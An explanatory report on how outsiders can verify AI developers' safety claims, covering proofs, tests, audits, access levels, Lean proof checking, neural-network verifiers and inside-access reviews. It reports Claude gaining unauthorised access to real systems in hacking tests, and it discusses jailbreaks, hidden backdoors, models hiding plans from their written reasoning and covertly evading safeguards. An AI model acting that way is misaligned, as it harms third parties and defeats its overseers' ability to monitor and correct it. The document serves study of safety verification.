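# Independent verification of AI developers' safety proofs and claims

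## What an outside reviewer has to check

In independent verification, outside reviewers check whether a developer's claims about the safety of its AI models are true. A developer is the company or laboratory that builds a model, and an outside reviewer is any person or body that the developer does not control.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a long document with each major model, often called a system card, which describes the model's properties and risks. Most of the material behind these documents stays inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that much of it is confidential for good reason, but think outsiders are right to distrust a company that assesses itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already recommended in 2020 that auditors get privileged access to private information so that they could judge developers'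 claims, but conceded that nobody had yet worked out how to do this.

A model's architecture is the design that determines which computations it performs and in what order. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. The same architecture with two different sets of weights gives two models, which may behave quite differently, so a reviewer needs to know early on whether a claim concerns the design alone or the design with one particular set of weights.

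### Four kinds of safety claim

Some claims are theorems about a network or an architecture. For example, a developer might prove that a road-sign recognition network still outputs "stop sign" when each pixel of a given photograph is changed by at most a small amount. Such a proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but the developer must first write a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved.

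A measured test result covers only the cases tested. If a model refused 4,950 of 5,000 requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, that is a fact about those 5,000 requests, and anything the developer says about other requests is an inference.

A safety case is a developer's structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might argue that a coding assistant can work unattended inside the company because it never managed to break out of its closed environment in tests, a second program monitors its actions, and staff can stop it within a minute. Each of these reasons needs its own support, which may be a theorem, a test or just the company's word.

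Finally, a developer may claim that it follows its own procedures, for example that no model reaches staff until the safety team has signed it off. Testing the model cannot show whether this is true. Such claims still matter because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, many risks depend as much on the controls and habits around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives as examples whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model, and how the company responds when the monitoring finds something worrying.

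### Three questions for every claim

Any claim can go wrong in three ways. The conclusion may not follow from the evidence, the claimed property may not be the one that matters, or the model examined may not be the model in use. Suppose, for example, that a developer announces that "this new architecture cannot output X", where X is a set of instructions for making a nerve agent.

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. The invented architecture adds a gate after the scoring. The gate holds a list of forbidden passages that together define X, and it sets the probability of any token that would complete one of them to zero. The proof starts with an empty answer, which contains no forbidden passage. If the answer so far contains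 none, the next token cannot complete one, so no answer of any length contains one. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so the developer can call it a theorem about the architecture.

The conclusion nearly follows, but the proof assumes that the gate always leaves some token to choose, and the list might rule out every candidate. Programs often block a token by subtracting a very large number *c* from its score. The probability of token *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, is *e* to the power *s*ᵢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates. If the gate subtracts *c* from every score, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the forbidden tokens keep their original probabilities. This is plausible because many programs discard all but a few of the most likely candidates before they draw, and the list could easily rule out those few. The developer would have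 to add a rule for this case, such as making the model stop writing, and prove the theorem again.

When a developer offers a test result instead of a proof, the same question becomes statistical. Suppose 10,000 attempts to extract X all fail. If those attempts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, its true rate of producing X is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still produce X up to 300 times a day, so the test does not show that the model cannot produce X. The estimate also may not hold for people who are trying to extract X, because their requests are not a random sample.

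Suppose the developer repairs the proof, so that it establishes beyond doubt that certain passages never appear. The public wants a different guarantee, that nobody learns from the model how to make a nerve agent. The theorem would still be true if the model gave the instructions in other words, in Portuguese, in a cipher proposed by the user, or as a computer program that prints them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that this gap is hard to close for general-purpose systems because what they can do depends on the context, the prompt, the tools attached to them and the other software they interact with. Whoever sets the scope of a claim therefore has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

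Tests, like proofs, can miss the relevant property. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, agreed in November 2026, of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). Staff of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will carry out the review at OpenAI's offices.

The reviewer also has to check which model the evidence concerns. The developer in the example might switch the gate off in a version for its own researchers, shorten the list to make the service faster, or add a program that rewrites the model's answers after they have passed the gate. The theorem would still be correct after any of these changes, but the public would be unprotected. New weights would not affect the theorem, but the 10,000 tests would need repeating.

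Reviewers have to check which version of a model was tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, and have swapped in weaker or compressed versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity cyber "jailbreak" (a way of getting the model to give help with hacking that it is supposed to refuse), but the public had to take its word for that. Apollo Research is concerned about earlier versions. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the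 finished model shortly before release, when the company might already have been using earlier versions internally for a long time.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and audit, terms that people use loosely. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as that a training run used no more than a stated amount of computing power. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor of the most advanced AI must come from outside the organisation and have deep access to non-public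 information. They grade such audits by four levels of assurance.

In this case, verification means checking the proof about the gate, while evaluation means sending the model thousands of prompts to see what it will reveal about nerve agents. An auditor might do both, and would also ask who in the company has the authority to switch the gate off.

Other fields define these terms differently. Computer scientists often reserve "verification" for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) explains that the International Organization for Standardization uses "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. Under the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, most outside work at the start of 2026 was still measurement, and little of it confirmed particular claims. They attribute this partly to developers, whose claims were seldom specific enough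 to confirm.

It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party review, the developer examines itself. The term "second-party" is less settled. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022) it means a review by the other side of a contract or someone that side has hired, while *Pragmatic auditing* also counts a different team within the same organisation. A third-party review comes from an independent body. Some people also use "third-party audit" for a review by a consultant whom the developer pays, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that this may not count as external oversight, because the developer is paying for it.

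Governments mostly accept self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) analysed 136 provisions on the evaluation and verification of AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that offer a choice between the two.

### What a reviewer can reach

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. A single successful attempt would refute the claim about X, but no number of failed attempts would prove it. With white-box access, the reviewer can also inspect the weights and internal states and run computations on them. The reviewer could then analyze the architecture to check whether the gate works as the proof assumes.

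Grey-box access lies between the two, and authors define it differently. Brundage and colleagues mean a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before answering or the probabilities it gives to each token. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the term covers logs, standing instructions and records of the model's tool use, but not the weights. A business that runs somebody else's model has roughly this level of access.

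Organisational access covers the company itself and can include board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, system logs and interviews with staff. A reviewer with full white-box access to one copy of the model still needs records and interviews to tell whether the company runs another copy without the gate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore grades model and organisational access together, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information. The grades are an attempt to spell out what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI means by "appropriate" access. Outsiders have mostly had the lowest grade, although there is evidence that black-box tests miss problems.

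### Who the reviewers are in late 2026

University groups generally work with only public information and models that anyone can use. When they find flaws, they often do not know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known of the non-profits. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the security company Irregular are more specialised. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators. The term means outside reviewers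 who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff, but safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access on offer fell far short of an employee's.

Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. An international network of ten such institutes has published three joint testing exercises, but its members' roles differ. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which Singapore and Britain led the testing, while Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili.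 There is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that an evaluator that takes part in an evaluation is independent only if it can also judge and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and sustain its work over time.

Assurance firms are the newest to this work. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that evaluations tend to cover only performance. As of September 2026, nobody had settled which of these bodies would check the leading American developers, and the White House was inclined to let the industry police itself.

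### Five views of how to check

People who want outsiders to check safety claims disagree about the method. Some want developers to publish proofs that a computer can check step by step, so that readers don't have to trust the author's or a reviewer's reasoning. Apollo Research and others would place expert reviewers inside the company, with the same access as employees. Advocates of open research want universities and independent researchers to be free to probe models and publish what they find. Others favor audits under law or public agreement, such as those in Illinois. The largest developers there must commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A fifth group favors cryptography, especially zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer show that a statement about its hidden data is true without revealing anything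 else about the data.

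## The case for proofs that anyone can check by machine

A proof may take years to find and minutes to check. Advocates of machine-checked proofs want to use this difference by having the developer publish a formal proof, written for a computer to check. The reviewer would then run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter who found it, how, or why.

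In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to use machine-checkable proofs for a simpler problem, running a stranger's program safely. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that an operating system publish a safety policy, for example that a program may not touch another program's memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, stressed that the host computer can check the proof quickly, without cryptography or consulting anyone else, while the supplier does the hard work of producing it. The host also checks the proof against the exact copy of the program it is about to run, so nobody can pass off a proof about one version as a proof about another.

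### Extending the idea to AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only sure way to control an AI more intelligent than people. Such an AI cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as they kept control of the specification and the proof checker.

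The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for Metamath, a system that can express ordinary mathematics. They expect AI to shorten the search for a proof by choosing good intermediate goals. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, trying every combination takes about a trillion attempts (2⁴⁰). Someone who knows what the first 20 steps have to establish can search the two halves separately, which takes about two million attempts (2²⁰ + 2²⁰).

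Tegmark and Omohundro want to enforce the scheme with chips and operating systems that run only programs that have a valid proof. They compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy experts before it can sell a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the requirement. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

They also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, because a computer has only finitely many states. This is right in principle, since checking every state would prove any true property. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

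Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the finished systems in their plan would generally be ordinary code. AI would train networks to discover useful algorithms, which people or other AIs would then rewrite in that form. The models that developers sell in 2026 are still neural networks, so a reviewer who wants a proof about one needs other methods.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

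Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), with fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

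The gate that blocks nerve-agent instructions had a specification but no world model, so the theorem could only be about text. Proving that nobody comes to harm would also require a model of what readers do with the text.

Some tasks are easy to specify and need only a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a list. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world.

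Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The scale for specifications, for example, runs from having none, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to an account of everything people might want. On the scale for verifiers, ad hoc testing is near the bottom and a proof short enough for a person to read is at the top. A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure also counts as a guarantee. But people don't have to be able to read the proof, because they can read the few hundred lines of the checker instead.

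Their case against relying on tests is partly historical. OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers with a better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. A developer could also hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) in a model, and testers would have practically no chance of finding it.

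Critics may object that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as *n* grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, it falls to 37 per cent after a thousand steps. An AI agent that works for days takes many more steps, so the world model would have to be extremely accurate.

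### Progress since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme had one part to build a common platform for writing world models and specifications and checking certificates, and another to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI that would do the proving. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the second part (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple had concluded that ordinary progress in frontier models would soon provide most of the abilities the team was meant to develop.

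That was a good forecast. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work and ran to some 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

ARIA has since widened the work on the platform and turned towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for everyday software and hardware, including the code on Android phones and the systems that contain AI agents. People can write precise specifications for programs like these. Such proofs would make the software and hardware around a model safer, even if nobody can yet prove much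 about the model itself.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

A theorem in Lean consists of a name, a statement and a proof. Lean treats the statement as a description of the objects that would count as proofs of it. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small core program, the kernel, checks that a proposed object fits the description. People and AIs build these objects with much larger helper programs, but a bug in a helper does no harm as long as the kernel catches the faulty result. The reviewer therefore has to trust the kernel but not the helper programs.

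The reviewer also has to know what the proof assumes. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that an author can type the word "sorry" in place of a proof and Lean will treat the goal as finished. But Lean can list every axiom (a statement taken as true without proof) that a theorem depends on, and "sorry" appears in that list as an extra axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms: roughly, that two statements which imply each other count as equal, that one can pick a member from any non-empty collection, and that things grouped together count as the same thing.

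The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that affected its soundness. Careful reviewers therefore run several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each one.

No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include zero, and the resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

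An author may also prove something weaker than the headline result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the work came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

Reading the statement being proved can be a large job. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, requires over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. A developer that wanted to prove a language model harmless would first have to define harm, because no mathematical library contains a definition of it, and outsiders would have to read every definition and agree on it.

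### The Riemann hypothesis check

The best demonstration of the method so far came from a company with an obvious interest in the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no human-readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

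The reviewers started with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a version in Mathlib long before there was a proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof. Apart from the definition of the zeta function, the statement takes a single line: every zero of the function has real part ½, except for the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

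However, an author could give a familiar name to a different statement somewhere in 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people also had Lean process all the code from the beginning and got the same result.

Finally, the reviewers exported the raw proof as a file with no program in it, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with the check. Several kernels accepted it. Two checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorem depends only on the three usual axioms. One kernel took 28 minutes on a large computer,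 and another took just over three minutes.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that this version proves exactly the same statements and that all six kernels he ran accepted it, after five hours. Sutherland got the same result in his own runs.

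Outsiders thus confirmed the work of a company's employee and its AI within a day, without having to understand the argument. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof. That may be acceptable for a safety claim, because the public mainly needs to know that the theorem is true.

Not everyone can run these checks on their own computer. Sutherland advises using a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory to repeat the full check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory and the company lent him access to a bigger one. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They published what others need to repeat the work without Anthropic's tools, but a reviewer of a safety proof would do well to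 use equipment and software that the developer did not supply.

### How a neural-network verifier works

Lean checks a proof that somebody has already found, whereas a neural-network verifier searches for the proof itself. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.

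Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The middle values, h₁ and h₂, come from a common kind of unit called a ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose the output y is the distance in metres that a robot arm keeps from a worker's hand, and the developer claims y never falls below 0.25. There are infinitely many inputs, so no number of tests can prove the claim.

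The quickest method is to calculate interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest values at each stage. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and at most 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The output is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because the calculation pairs the lowest h₁, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.6, with the highest h₂, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.8.

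The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. If it is zero or negative, h₂ is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3. If it is positive, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. These cases cover every input, so y is always at least 0.3 and the claim is true. No better bound is possible, because y is exactly 0.3 when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3.

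The two cases form a certificate. To check it, an outsider only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and redo two short calculations. The outsider doesn't need to know how the verifier found that split or how many other approaches it tried first.

Large networks are hard to verify because each unit can split the problem and double the number of cases. With 300 units, there could be more cases than atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers avoid most of the splits by computing bounds first. In the example, x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so h₁ never needs a split.

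### Certificates for real networks

When a verifier finds an input that breaks the rule, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. But users have traditionally had to trust a verifier's report that no such input exists, even though verifiers have bugs and rounding errors like other programs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed a verifier called Marabou so that it also writes out a certificate.

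The certificate is a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers for the network's equations in each final case. In the second case of the robot-arm example, the equations are y = h₁ − h₂, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The checker multiplies them by 1, 1 and −1 and adds the results to get y = 1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.3, y cannot be below 0.25. This check needs only elementary algebra, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

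Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 small networks from a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Marabou reported no violation in 113 of 180 queries. The certificates for these contained more than 1.46 million final cases, of which the checker rejected 77. A slower and more precise program then showed that Marabou's answer was right in all 77, although its certificate was wrong. Writing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding the answer. The certificates did not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before its search, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed.

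Since the reviewer now relies on the checker, the next step is to verify the checker itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou. It recommends functional programming languages, in which researchers can both write a precise checker and prove it sound. This is feasible because the checker is far simpler than the verifier.

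Another line of work makes the certificates easier to produce. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the verifier first builds a simplified network whose behaviour covers everything the original can do. The certificate has two parts, which show that the simplified network covers the original and that the simplified network is safe. Any verifier can do the initial search, even one that cannot produce certificates, because the proof is built only after the search succeeds.

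An outsider needs the network's weights to check this kind of certificate. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to add a zero-knowledge proof that the check succeeded.

### Compact proofs

A verifier that splits cases doesn't use any understanding of what a network is doing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get shorter proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a network's weights back into an algorithm that people can understand.

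Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models had a single layer, differed only in their random starting points, and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then devised 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a model's accuracy, and tried the approach on another 604 models with lists of other lengths.

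Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any weights in this architecture, a certain calculation never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on one set of weights. If the developers retrain the model, the theorem still holds, and they only need to repeat the calculation.

The most obvious method is to run the model on all 64⁴ possible lists, nearly 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers found that the models put about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the number just below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This let the researchers check only lists with at most three different numbers, which cut the work to about 34 million operations and still guaranteed an accuracy of at least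 95.3 per cent. A proof with about 2 million operations guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Each part may contribute only a little noise in practice, but the worst cases add up. One variant bounded some of this noise more crudely, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003 per cent, although the models were nearly always right. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs. The problem is likely to be worse in a language model with many layers, because far more of the network is unexplained and errors can build up much further.

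Later researchers have also used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites further work by Wu (2024), Jaburi (2025) and their colleagues, recommends turning a proposed explanation of a network into a proof, then checking how short the proof is and how much it guarantees. A vague or mistaken explanation gives a long proof or a weak guarantee. An outside reviewer could use this to test a developer's claim to understand how its model works, provided the developer hands over the weights.

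## The case for expert reviewers with inside access

A proof checker cannot verify most safety claims. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Misalignment means AI models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers this and two other dangers in 186 pages. Its evidence on misalignment combines test results, facts about training, experience with earlier models and descriptions of safeguards. Some of this evidence is confidential, and much of it would mean little to a reader outside the field. People who favour reviewers with inside access argue that somebody qualified has to read all of it and judge how strong it is.

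Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material, under strict terms, to outsiders such as financial auditors, possible buyers of the company, and security specialists hired to break into their systems.

### What inside readers have found

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

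METR, the non-profit evaluator, obtained the survey questions. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic had also described the abilities in question as ones "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged employees towards the reassuring answer.

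Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently and that it then went back to them. Only the confidential material showed that one of the five never gave a direct answer and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote in a summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

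Questions from an outsider can also make a company recheck its own records. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that when the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

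Anthropic found a similar mistake in August 2026. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In both cases Anthropic found the mistake itself, but only while preparing an answer for somebody outside the company.

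### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to turn such reviews into a profession. Auditors would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. They would choose their own measures of safety, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one.

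Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much the auditors had to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice as of January 2026. The auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best.
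- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the auditors assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The auditors would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

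For the developer whose gate blocks instructions for making a nerve agent, a level 1 auditor might test the copy of the model that the company supplies and accept its word that customers get the same one. A level 2 auditor might also read the deployment records and interview the engineers. At level 4 the auditor would have to establish that the company is not secretly running another copy without the gate. That is much harder, because records and interviews only cover what the company admits to having.

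Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and to treat the conclusion as expired as soon as any assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily.

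### How to review a safety case

Anthropic's argument about misalignment in the August report is a good example of what a reviewer has to work through. It has eight numbered claims, six of which fit into a table. Anthropic separates misalignment that its staff know about from misalignment they have missed. It also separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

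| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Chance of mitigating a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (claim 3) | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (claim 4) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low (claim 8) | No separate claim |

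The other two claims support the whole table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought sufficiently about how harm could come about.

Unknown pervasive misalignment can cause a catastrophe only if a model has it and the safeguards fail. The claims give likelihoods in words, so these numbers are invented. If the chance of such misalignment is 2 per cent and the safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.8 per cent. A reviewer who accepts the 40 per cent but puts the chance of misalignment at 10 per cent gets a risk of 4 per cent.

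This multiplication gives the wrong answer if the two failures have a common cause. A model that is very good at acting covertly could both pass the tests for misalignment and get round the safeguards, so among misaligned models that pass the tests, the safeguards would fail far more than 40 per cent of the time. Much therefore depends on claim 1, and a reviewer with little time should probably start there.

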